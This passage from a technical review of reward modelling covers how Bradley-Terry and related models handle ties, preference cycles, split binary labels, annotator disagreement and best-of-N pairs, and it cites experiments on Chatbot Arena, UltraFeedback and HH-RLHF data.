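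Adding these ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made the results worse. Versions of DPO based on Rao-Kupper and Davidson avoided this decline and did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. They were also better at recognising ties in new translations. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 33% of tied pairs and 87% of clear ones, while the Rao-Kupper version identified 72% and 75%. But the experiment favours models based on reward differences, because Chen and colleagues defined a tie as a small difference in score.

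Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. They counted pairs with identical scores as ties and varied the share of ties in the training data from 0% to 30% in steps of 10 percentage points. TODO, their Rao-Kupper version of DPO, had a higher average score than DPO across six standard benchmarks in all eight comparisons. For Llama, the lead was between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. For Mistral, the largest lead, 71.0% to 66.2%, came from training data with no ties, so better use of ties can't explain it. The threshold α also changes the loss on clear pairs, requiring a larger reward gap between the two responses before the loss becomes small.

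The same paper reports the only one of the three tests that uses human ties. On votes from the website Chatbot Arena, DPO's accuracy on test pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3% when ties made up 17% of the training data. TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% with α = 0.1, and from 77.5% to 77.9% with α = 0.5. This supports modelling ties explicitly, but the gain depends on the threshold α.

None of the three groups estimated the tie parameter from how often people declare ties. The values they chose imply very different tie rates for equally good responses.

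| Study | Source of the ties | Tie rate for equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Language models asked whether two responses were equally good | 67% (κ = 5) |
| Chen and colleagues | Closest automatic scores or rewards | 50% (κ = 3, or ν = 2) |
| Guo and colleagues | Identical GPT-4 scores, and votes on Chatbot Arena | 5% (α = 0.1) or 24% (α = 0.5) |

Chen and colleagues' 50% is the lowest rate that independent labels allow, and Guo and colleagues' values are well below it. Guo and colleagues chose α partly to keep training stable, and some runs diverged when α was 0.8 or higher.

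Researchers still use these models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a tournament between a language model's own moral arguments. The tournament produces ties, so the paper uses a Rao-Kupper fit to convert the results into rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Ties on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects far more human ties than any of these experiments used. Visitors write a prompt, read responses from two anonymous chatbots, and vote. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) lists four options: "A is better", "B is better", "Tie" and "Tie (both bad)". LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from the spring and summer of that year with the same four outcomes. "Tie" is less specific than "both good", since a voter can also use it for two mediocre responses.

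*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in each of three Arena datasets, covering text chat, web search and images, with the rest split evenly between the two sides. Guo and colleagues counted 29.4% in an earlier release. Both figures combine the two tie buttons, so they don't show how often voters reject both responses.

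The ratings have also combined the two kinds of tie. In *Human level representation?*, an online discussion of the leaderboard, ehalit quotes early rating code that scored either kind as half a win for each chatbot. Arena's *FAQ* describes the current ratings as Bradley-Terry, and LMArena's published ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, implements that model and an extension for contextual information.

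On average, scoring a tie as half a win for each side has the same effect on a Bradley-Terry fit as deciding it by coin toss. The fitted gap therefore shrinks just as it does in a forced choice, even though voters could declare a tie.

Tang and colleagues tested whether ties should affect the ratings. They went through the votes in order, predicting each one from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for ties improved the predictions, even though ties still counted when measuring accuracy. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the web search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Across four rating systems, the average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3%, and skipping the same number of random votes brought no improvement. If the labels are independent, we should expect a small gain, because the remaining votes are discordant and the Bradley-Terry formula is exact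 for discordant votes.

They also found that ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy, which fits the idea that two good responses often tie. Independent labels also predict more ties on prompts so hard that both chatbots fail, but the hardest prompts showed no significant increase in ties.

The gap between two chatbots' ratings had little effect on how often they tied. The tie rate dropped only for the most unequal tenth of pairs, by 4–11%. Tang and colleagues read this as evidence against treating a tie as a sign of equal ability. But Davidson's model also predicts a small effect, so the result is weaker evidence against that model than it seems. If equally rated chatbots tie 35% of the time, the model predicts that a lead of one reward unit, or about 174 Elo points, lowers the rate only to 32%.

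These results also allow a rough check of the one-half bound. The tie probability under independent labels can be written as

P(tie) = 1/2 + 2(p_A − 1/2)(p_B − 1/2)

If voters labelled each response good or bad independently and declared a tie whenever the labels matched, two chatbots with the same average approval rate should tie in at least half of votes, averaged over many prompts and voters, unless one tends to do well where the other does badly. But Arena's most closely rated chatbots tie in roughly 30–40% of votes, about as often as other pairs, which is hard to reconcile with this model. Many people who would accept both responses probably still vote for the one they prefer.

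*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* gives "both bad" its own probability. It adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a score fixed at zero to the Rao-Kupper model, so "both bad" becomes more likely when both real chatbots have low scores. The zero point gives the scores an absolute meaning, though the plain "Tie" button still covers pairs of responses ranging from mediocre to excellent.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the company's arena, where users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad", but the ratings count both kinds of tie as 0.5 in a Bradley-Terry fit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded copy of the Arena votes, separates the two. It scores a tie as 0.5 and "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss, so a vote against both chatbots looks like a win for one of them.

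## What patterns of judgments over three or more responses can each model produce?

An annotator with three responses to the same prompt can compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. The results may be consistent with a ranking, or they may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whether a model allows cycles depends on its assumptions about an annotator who sees the same response in two comparisons, which never happens when there is only one pair.

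### Fixed and fresh labels

Independent labels extend to several comparisons in two ways. Under fixed labels, the annotator decides once whether each response is acceptable and uses that decision in every comparison. Under fresh labels, the annotator judges both responses again in each comparison, so a response may be judged acceptable in one comparison and unacceptable in the next.

With fixed labels, an annotator either approves or rejects each response, and one response beats another only if the annotator approved the first and rejected the second. If A beats B, the annotator rejected B, so B can't beat C. One annotator can therefore never strictly rank A over B over C or produce a cycle. Three responses allow only seven patterns: one response beats two that tie (three ways), two tied responses beat the third (three ways), or all three tie.

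If each comparison draws new labels for its two responses, comparing three responses in pairs can produce all 27 combinations of wins, losses and ties, including cycles. When the two labels differ in all three pairs, the results follow the Bradley-Terry model with independent comparisons, because the link between the two models applies to each comparison separately.

In a forced choice, even fixed labels can produce a cycle if the annotator tosses a coin whenever two labels match. A cycle is possible only when all three labels are the same, and the three coin tosses then form one a quarter of the time. With approval logits of 2, 1 and 0, all three labels match in 34% of cases, so about 8% of cases produce a cycle.

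The Gumbel-noise version of the Bradley-Terry model also has a fixed form, in which the annotator perceives each response's value once, with some error, and reuses it in every comparison. Any three values then give a ranking, although each pair on its own still follows the Bradley-Terry formula. InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole sets of responses, so they could not have produced a cycle within one ranking.

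### Three independent comparisons

Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model as though every comparison were independent, so all eight combinations of results on three pairs are possible. If the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881.

| Result | A–B × B–C × A–C | Probability |
|---|---|---|
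| A over B over C | 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 | 0.471 |
| A over C over B | 0.731 × 0.269 × 0.881 | 0.173 |
| B over A over C | 0.269 × 0.731 × 0.881 | 0.173 |
| B over C over A | 0.269 × 0.731 × 0.119 | 0.023 |
| C over A over B | 0.731 × 0.269 × 0.119 | 0.023 |
| C over B over A | 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.119 | 0.009 |
| Cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 | 0.064 |
| Cycle: B beats A, A beats C, C beats B | 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 | 0.064 |

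The results match the order of the rewards less than half the time, and they form a cycle 12.7% of the time. The two directions are equally likely because each response wins exactly one comparison in either cycle. With win probabilities written as e^a/(e^a + e^b), the numerators multiply to e^(a+b+c) in both directions, and the denominators are the same three sums. The total probability of a cycle is

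2e^(a+b+c) / [(e^a + e^b)(e^b + e^c)(e^a + e^c)]

This is largest when the rewards are equal, at 1/4.

These cycles arise by chance. If annotators repeated each comparison many times, A would usually beat both B and C, and B would usually beat C. In a systematic cycle, each response beats the next in most judgments, however many times annotators repeat the comparisons. Neither Bradley-Terry rewards nor binary labels can produce a systematic cycle, because the response with the higher reward or approval probability wins more often.

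Adding a third response can also show whether forced choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or come from independent labels with ties broken by coin toss, which a single pair can't show. If the approval probabilities of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the label model gives A a 70% chance of beating B, B a 70% chance of beating C, and A a 90% chance of beating C. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the two 70% figures gives A an 84% chance of beating C, because it multiplies the odds (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9). Telling 84% from 90% reliably would take roughly a thousand judgments of each pair, far more than developers normally collect.

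### Graded labels

Two levels are too few for a ranking of three, but an annotator with nine grades can strictly rank up to nine responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* builds a reward model on this idea without asking annotators for grades. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and the researchers take its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next word, rescaled to add up to 1. They treat the grades of two responses as independent draws:

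P(A beats B) = sum over grades s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

For example, on a three-grade scale, A might get grades 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and B with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Then A beats B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, B beats A with probability 0.13, and the grades match with probability 0.30. With only two grades, A beats B with probability p_A(1 − p_B), the probability that the annotator approves of A but not B.

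Training maximises the probability that the recorded winner gets a higher grade than the loser. Equal grades count as a failed prediction, so training discourages them even when two responses are equally good. The paper proves that moving probability to the next higher grade for the winner, or to the next lower grade for the loser, never lowers the objective.

If grades are continuous and the differences between them follow a logistic distribution, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. A model with nine discrete grades can only approximate this, but it can represent a response that some annotators love and others hate by giving high probability to both ends of the scale.

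The researchers trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 pairs. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model they listed. In a fairer comparison, replacing the graded loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered the scores by 1.1–2.1%. In a separate role-play test, the graded model averaged 64.3%, against 63.5% for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 64.2% for Bradley-Terry with an added margin, so adding the margin removed most of the graded model's small advantage.

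Unlike binary labels, grades can also produce systematic cycles. Suppose each response gets one of three equally likely grades:

- A: 2, 4 or 9
- B: 1, 6 or 8
- C: 3, 5 or 7

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine combinations. Mathematicians call these nontransitive dice. All three responses have an average grade of 5, and the graded reward model uses the average as its final score, so the cycle disappears from the rewards. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested rules that compare an AI judge's grade distributions directly. The rules allow cycles but produced negligibly few compared with asking the judge to choose between two responses.

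### Preference models without a single score

The most general preference-variable model gives every pair its own win probability, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.9, three independent comparisons produce that cycle with probability 0.73 and the reverse cycle with probability 0.001. A model with one score per response can't represent these win probabilities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

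A network that reads both responses together can represent it, because its prediction can depend on any feature of the pair. For example, PairRM reads the prompt and both responses as one text. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, and swapping the order of two responses can change the prediction.

The General Preference Model avoids both problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector instead of a single number, and the network still reads only one response at a time. In two dimensions, if A has coordinates (x_A, y_A) and B has (x_B, y_B), the log odds that A wins are

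x_A y_B − y_A x_B

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the log odds. If every response has a second coordinate of 1, the formula becomes x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If instead the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70 (log odds 0.87). With enough dimensions, the vectors can represent any set of pairwise preferences among a fixed set of responses.

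One test of the General Preference Model used cycles built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The criterion changed between comparisons, so A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the results in four small datasets, and Bradley-Terry models predicted 50–63%. Bradley-Terry models give each response a single score, so they can get at most two of the three results in a cycle right, and 63% is close to that maximum. The test shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but not that annotators using one set of instructions produce them.

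The General Preference Model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Its best average was 82.3% against 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Cycles cannot explain the gain, because RewardBench has only two responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train chatbots. Those trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates against GPT-4-Turbo in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7–4.9 percentage points. They also wrote longer responses, and after a correction for length their win rates were lower in 10 of the 12.

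### Reading two responses together when there are no cycles

Joint reading can help even when the data contain a perfect ranking. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, trained models to judge how realistic vehicles looked in generated driving videos. They made two worse versions of each video by guiding the generator on every second or every fourth frame instead of every frame. Crops of the same vehicle from the three versions then had a known order, so no annotator was needed and no cycle was possible.

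Both reward models used the same frozen image network to extract features from each crop. The pairwise model fed the features of two crops into a small network in both orders and combined the outputs so that swapping the crops reversed the prediction. The pointwise model scored each crop separately and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The pairwise model predicted 95% of test pairs correctly, and the pointwise model predicted 91% correctly.

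A single score could in principle have ranked every crop correctly, so the ability to represent cycles doesn't explain the difference. Seeing two versions of the same vehicle probably makes defects easier to spot. The baseline's scores also had to lie between 0 and 1, so it could never predict a win with a probability above sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. It could still order crops correctly, but the limit changes how it learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading. ReinDriveGen then uses each video's win rate against 15 others as its reward, which turns the pairwise predictions back into one score per video.

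### How often judgments are cyclic

Most of the evidence concerns AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an inconsistency rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge, where an inconsistency is any case in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

A rate like this is consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, which produces cycles 12.7% of the time for rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and up to 25% of the time when the rewards are closer together. The model therefore predicts more cycles among responses of similar quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found this pattern for GPT-4-Turbo, whose judgments were generally less consistent when the chatbots it compared were closer in performance.

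Repeated comparisons provide a better test. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation.

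The researchers looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. For example, if the first two rates are both 80%, this condition requires at least 80% for A against C, while the Bradley-Terry model sets the rate at about 94%. A rate of 60% would violate both requirements without creating a systematic cycle.

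In nearly all combinations of model and task, violations were larger than any single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order constant. In one cycle, a model choosing whom a runaway car should hit picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

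Chawla and colleagues explain this with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which the language model first picks one of several rankings at random and then compares the items. Condorcet's voting paradox shows how consistent individual rankings can produce a cycle when combined. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Fixed approval labels can't produce a cycle, even when annotators disagree, because A beats B more often than it loses exactly when more people approve of A than of B.

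On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five, and pooled human judgments needed 2.6. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B needed 3.1. These results matter most to developers who use AI judges to produce preference data. Neither these results nor the other studies, which measured only AI judges, show how often people produce cycles when comparing chatbot responses.

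### What Bradley-Terry training learns from data it can't represent

Pukdee and colleagues prove exactly when one score per response is enough. For each prompt, every response y must have a positive number h(y) such that the odds that y beats y′ are h(y)/h(y′) for every pair in the data. The reward is then log h(y). For three responses, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must therefore multiply to 1. In the 90% cycle above, they multiply to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

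When the condition fails, training still converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted win probabilities are from the true ones. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data, so the learned rewards depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

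This effect can be large. In the 90% cycle, if all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. If A and C are compared only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, A's fitted reward is 1.48 above B's, and B's is 1.48 above C's. The model then predicts that A beats C 95% of the time, although C wins 90% of those comparisons.

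Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data by altering a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no rewards could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. After 131,072 comparisons, training had recovered nearly the same rewards from both datasets. The average error in the predicted win probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data can reduce the first error towards zero, but part of the second will always remain because no rewards can reproduce the altered preferences.

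They also warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for datasets where someone made each winner by editing the loser, because the two responses are then not independent draws. However, a developer can detect a violation within a prompt only if the data include at least three responses to that prompt, with comparisons that form a closed loop.

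## What does a reward model learn when forced choices are split into independent labels?

A developer who has only forced choices can train on one label per response by labelling every winner 1 and every loser 0. The record that A beat B then becomes two rows, "A: 1" and "B: 0". Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend this recoding for its convenience. Any standard classifier can learn from these rows without handling two responses together.

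The classifier predicts a label of 1 with probability sigmoid(r), and a label of 0 with probability 1 − sigmoid(r), which equals sigmoid(−r). Each comparison therefore contributes

split loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner) − log sigmoid(−r_loser)

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5, and the annotator picks A, the two terms of the split loss are 0.13 and 0.97, which sum to 1.10. The Bradley-Terry loss for the same choice is 0.20.

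### The extra term in the loss

The two losses differ by an amount with a simple meaning.

1. Under independent labels, sigmoid(r_winner) × sigmoid(−r_loser) is the probability that the annotator approves of the winner and rejects the loser. The split loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.
2. The same probability equals the chance that the pair is discordant, multiplied by the chance that the winner is the approved response in a discordant pair.
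3. The second factor is sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), the Bradley-Terry probability.
4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

split loss = Bradley-Terry loss − log P(discordant)

In the example, P(discordant) is 0.41, and −log 0.41 is the missing 0.90. Since this probability is below 1, the split loss is always larger than the Bradley-Terry loss.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove the inequality by multiplying out the sigmoids. They use it to explain why a language model can learn preferences from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Lowering the split loss also lowers an upper bound on the Bradley-Terry loss, but this bound can be far too loose to be useful. For a winner with a score of 5 and a loser with a score of 3, the split loss is 3.06 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13.

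With m for the average of the two scores and d for their difference, the extra term is

−log P(discordant) = log(1 + cosh(m)/cosh(d/2))

Splitting the labels adds a term to the loss that grows as the average of the two scores moves away from zero and shrinks as the scores move apart. Training therefore favours scores that make "both approved" and "neither approved" improbable. Those outcomes are missing from the data only because the annotator could not choose them, but the recoded rows look as though the annotator found exactly one response acceptable in every pair.

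### What one comparison does to the scores

The extra term changes which response a training step affects most. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores in three pairs with the same score difference.

| Scores of winner and loser | Bradley-Terry: winner, loser | Split labels: winner, loser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.007, −0.95 |
| 1 and −1 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.27, −0.27 |
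| −3 and −5 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.95, −0.007 |

The Bradley-Terry gradient depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it is the same in every row. With split labels, the size of the gradient is 1 − sigmoid(r_winner) for the winner and sigmoid(r_loser) for the loser. In the first row, the classifier gives the winner a 99% chance of approval, so a label of 1 barely changes the winner's reward. It gives the loser a 95% chance, so a label of 0 produces a large gradient that lowers the loser's reward.

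That correction would be right if the annotator had rejected the loser. But an annotator who liked both responses and slightly preferred one would produce the same two rows. Jung and colleagues reduce the problem with reward shift, which subtracts a running average from the scores before computing the loss.

### The target is the win rate

The effect of many comparisons is easiest to see when the model can give each response its own score. If a response takes part in n comparisons and wins w of them, its score r appears in the total loss only through

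−w log sigmoid(r) − (n − w) log sigmoid(−r)

The derivative is n × sigmoid(r) − w, which is zero when sigmoid(r) = w/n, so the fitted score is the logit of the response's win rate. Sun and colleagues describe this as learning the probability that a response wins, instead of the probability that it beats a particular opponent. In practice, most responses appear in only one comparison, so a neural network estimates something like the average win rate of similar responses.

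Take three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let annotators compare every pair equally often according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Response | True reward | Win rate | Split-label score | Bradley-Terry fit, averaging zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | −1.42 | −1 |

The reward model's scores put the responses in the right order, but the gaps between scores are 42% too wide. With only two responses, the gap is twice what it should be. If A beats B with probability sigmoid(d), A's win rate has a logit of d and B's has a logit of −d, so their scores differ by 2d instead of d.

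Win rates are a poor measure of approval. Every comparison supplies one label of 1 and one of 0, so half the labels are positive even for a prompt with only terrible responses. If annotators settle concordant cases by coin toss, A wins 60% of the time in both the strong pair (approval probabilities 0.8 and 0.6) and the weak pair (0.4 and 0.2). Split labels then give A an apparent approval probability of 0.6 and B one of 0.4 for either pair.

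The fitted model also predicts matching labels within a pair, which never occur in its training data. With approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, independent labels would match in 48% of pairs, but labels recoded from a forced choice never match, because the winner always gets 1 and the loser 0. The second label adds no information, although the loss counts it as a separate observation. The fitted win rates are still correct, because each response's labels average to its win rate.

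### Responses with the same opponents

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities as long as it puts responses in the right order. The right order is enough for best-of-N, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Split labels preserve the ranking of responses by their underlying reward r if all responses to a prompt are compared with opponents from the same pool and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The win rate of a response y is then the average of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents z, which increases with r(y).

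Sun and colleagues prove a related inequality for this case:

logit(win rate of y) ≥ r(y) − log(average of e^r(z))

The last term is the same for every response, but the inequality only bounds the score from below, so it can't establish the order by itself. For a large pool with equal numbers of responses at rewards 2, 1 and 0, the bounds are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, and the actual scores are 0.87, 0 and −0.87.

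The gaps between scores are now smaller than the true gaps, whereas with three individual responses they were larger. When responses are compared against a common pool, the gap between two split-label scores can never exceed the gap between their rewards, because averaging over varied opponents flattens the win-rate curve. The three individual responses had no common pool. A was never compared with a response as good as itself, which raised its win rate, and C was never compared with one as bad as itself, which lowered its win rate.

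The two methods agree on the order even when annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for pairs drawn independently from one pool. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, its derivative with respect to r(y) is zero, which requires

average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = win rate of y

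The left side of the equation rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher Bradley-Terry reward. With split labels, the reward is the logit of the same win rate, so it ranks the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo, who derived it for data that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The methods also produce the same gaps if the developer draws winners and losers independently from separate pools. A response y appears as a winner in proportion to p+(y) and as a loser in proportion to p−(y), so the logit of its win rate is log(p+(y)/p−(y)). This is the reward that Pukdee and colleagues derived for the Bradley-Terry model.

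### Responses with different opponents

The reward model can rank responses in the wrong order when some are compared with stronger alternatives than others are. Suppose A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. A is compared with an equally good response 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. B is compared with C 90% of the time and with A 10% of the time.

- A wins 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.731 = 52% of its comparisons.
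- B wins 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 68% of its comparisons.

A classifier trained on the split labels scores A at 0.09 and B at 0.78, so best-of-N would return B, although A beats B 73% of the time. More data would only increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong order. This could happen to a developer who improves a chatbot in rounds and mostly compares responses from the same round, since later responses are then compared with better ones.

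The Bradley-Terry model recovers the right order because its loss depends on the opponent's reward. Winning half the time against a response with a reward of 2 implies a reward of 2. Recovering the order also requires the comparisons between A and B. Without them, no chain of comparisons would link A and its equal to B and C, and the data would not show which group is better.

A developer can also account for opponents without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) chooses the ranking that agrees with as many individual comparisons as possible. In the example, that ranking puts A above B, because A wins most of the direct comparisons between them. In the paper's simulations, this method did substantially better than existing ones when annotators differed and some pairs were compared more often than others.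 However, it produces a ranking, not a score, and finding the best ranking exactly becomes impractical when there are many items.

### Annotators who disagree

Social choice theorists know the win rate as a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a response's Borda score as the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, which is the quantity that split labels estimate.

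*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary Bradley-Terry training on uniformly sampled pairs ranks responses by their Borda count over all hidden contexts. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of these students prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to provide less of it. To add some numbers, suppose 80% of students value the other content by 1 unit more, and 20% value the grant information by 10 units more. The grant information is better by 1.2 units on average but wins only 20% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry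 training puts the grant information's reward 1.39 below the alternative's, and training on split labels puts it 2.77 below.

Recoding the choices can't recover how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Regression on numerical ratings would recover that order. Separate approval labels would help in this example if high-income students found the grant information acceptable, since they could approve of it while still preferring something else.

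Siththaranjan and colleagues also simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Every annotator valued an option below 0.8 at its number. An option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. Average value therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the win rate peaks at 90% just below 0.8 and is only 55% for the best option. Bradley-Terry training learned rewards that closely followed the win rates.

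Their experiment with real data used the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of a safe response and a harmful one produced by a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 4% of pairs. A model trained on both kinds of comparison, without any indication of which was which, did so in 25%.

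Disagreement also makes the Bradley-Terry ranking depend on the pool of opponents. For example, if 60% of annotators rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B always beats C. If comparisons between near-copies of the same response split evenly, A has the highest win rate when responses like C make up less than 20% of the pool, and B has the highest when they make up more. Since all responses face opponents from the same pool, the top-ranked response switches from A to B at this point under both Bradley-Terry training and split labels.

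A language model can easily produce such near-copies by rephrasing the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) tested their effect by training neural networks on synthetic preferences between topics. Adding near-copies changed which topic received the highest Bradley-Terry reward. The paper's remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, and with this weighting, adding near-copies barely changed the rewards. The developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

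Gölz and colleagues study how far such training can fall short of the best achievable average benefit in the worst case. They assume each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with benefits between 0 and 1 and a parameter β that sets how sharply choices depend on those benefits. If the trained model must stay close to its starting point, the best achievable average benefit can exceed the actual one by a factor that grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in each pair aren't sampled independently, that factor can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed β.

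### Pairs selected by best-of-N

Developers often create this kind of dependence deliberately by sampling N responses, asking a judge to pick the best one, and pairing it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs, assuming that the judge always picks the response with the highest underlying reward.

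They start with a simplified version in which the loser is a fresh random sample, independent of the winner. The learned reward is then the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as a best-of-N winner than as an ordinary sample. Let F(y) be the share of ordinary samples that are no better than y. If each individual response is rare, this gives approximately

r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

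The rewards rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between rewards depend on N and on the system that generated the responses. The best response scores 0.69 above the median one when N = 2 and 10.4 above it when N = 16, although the judge's opinion of the two hasn't changed. Winners and losers are independent here, so split labels have the same target.

In real datasets, the loser usually comes from the same N samples as the winner, chosen either at random or as the worst. The winner is then always better than the loser, so training a Bradley-Terry model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between their rewards, and no finite set of rewards is optimal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the developer limits the size of the rewards, the learned gaps approach, as N grows, those from the corresponding setup where the loser is drawn independently.

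Split labels do have a finite target for every response except the very best and worst. For a randomly chosen loser, the odds of winning are

(N − 1)F^(N−1) / (1 − F^(N−1))

With N = 2, the score is logit(F), so the median response gets 0. With N = 16, it beats the other 15 samples in only 0.05% of its comparisons, so nearly all its labels are 0 and its score is −7.7, even if an annotator would have approved of it.

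A larger N makes the gaps wider and so easier to learn, but it also concentrates the comparisons on a few top responses, leaving little information about the rest. In a simulation with independent losers, Pukdee and colleagues found that a larger N worked better for small datasets, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

On real prompts from UltraFeedback, with another reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The larger dataset needed half as many generated responses but four times as many judgments. As the dataset grew, smaller values of N matched the accuracy of larger ones but did not exceed it.

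The formula for r(y) also implies that the gap between two responses grows with the share of samples between them. The researchers tested this by changing the mix of responses before selecting the best of four. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They attribute the improvement to mediocre but harmless responses, which widen the gap between harmful and acceptable ones.

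## How have split labels performed in experiments?

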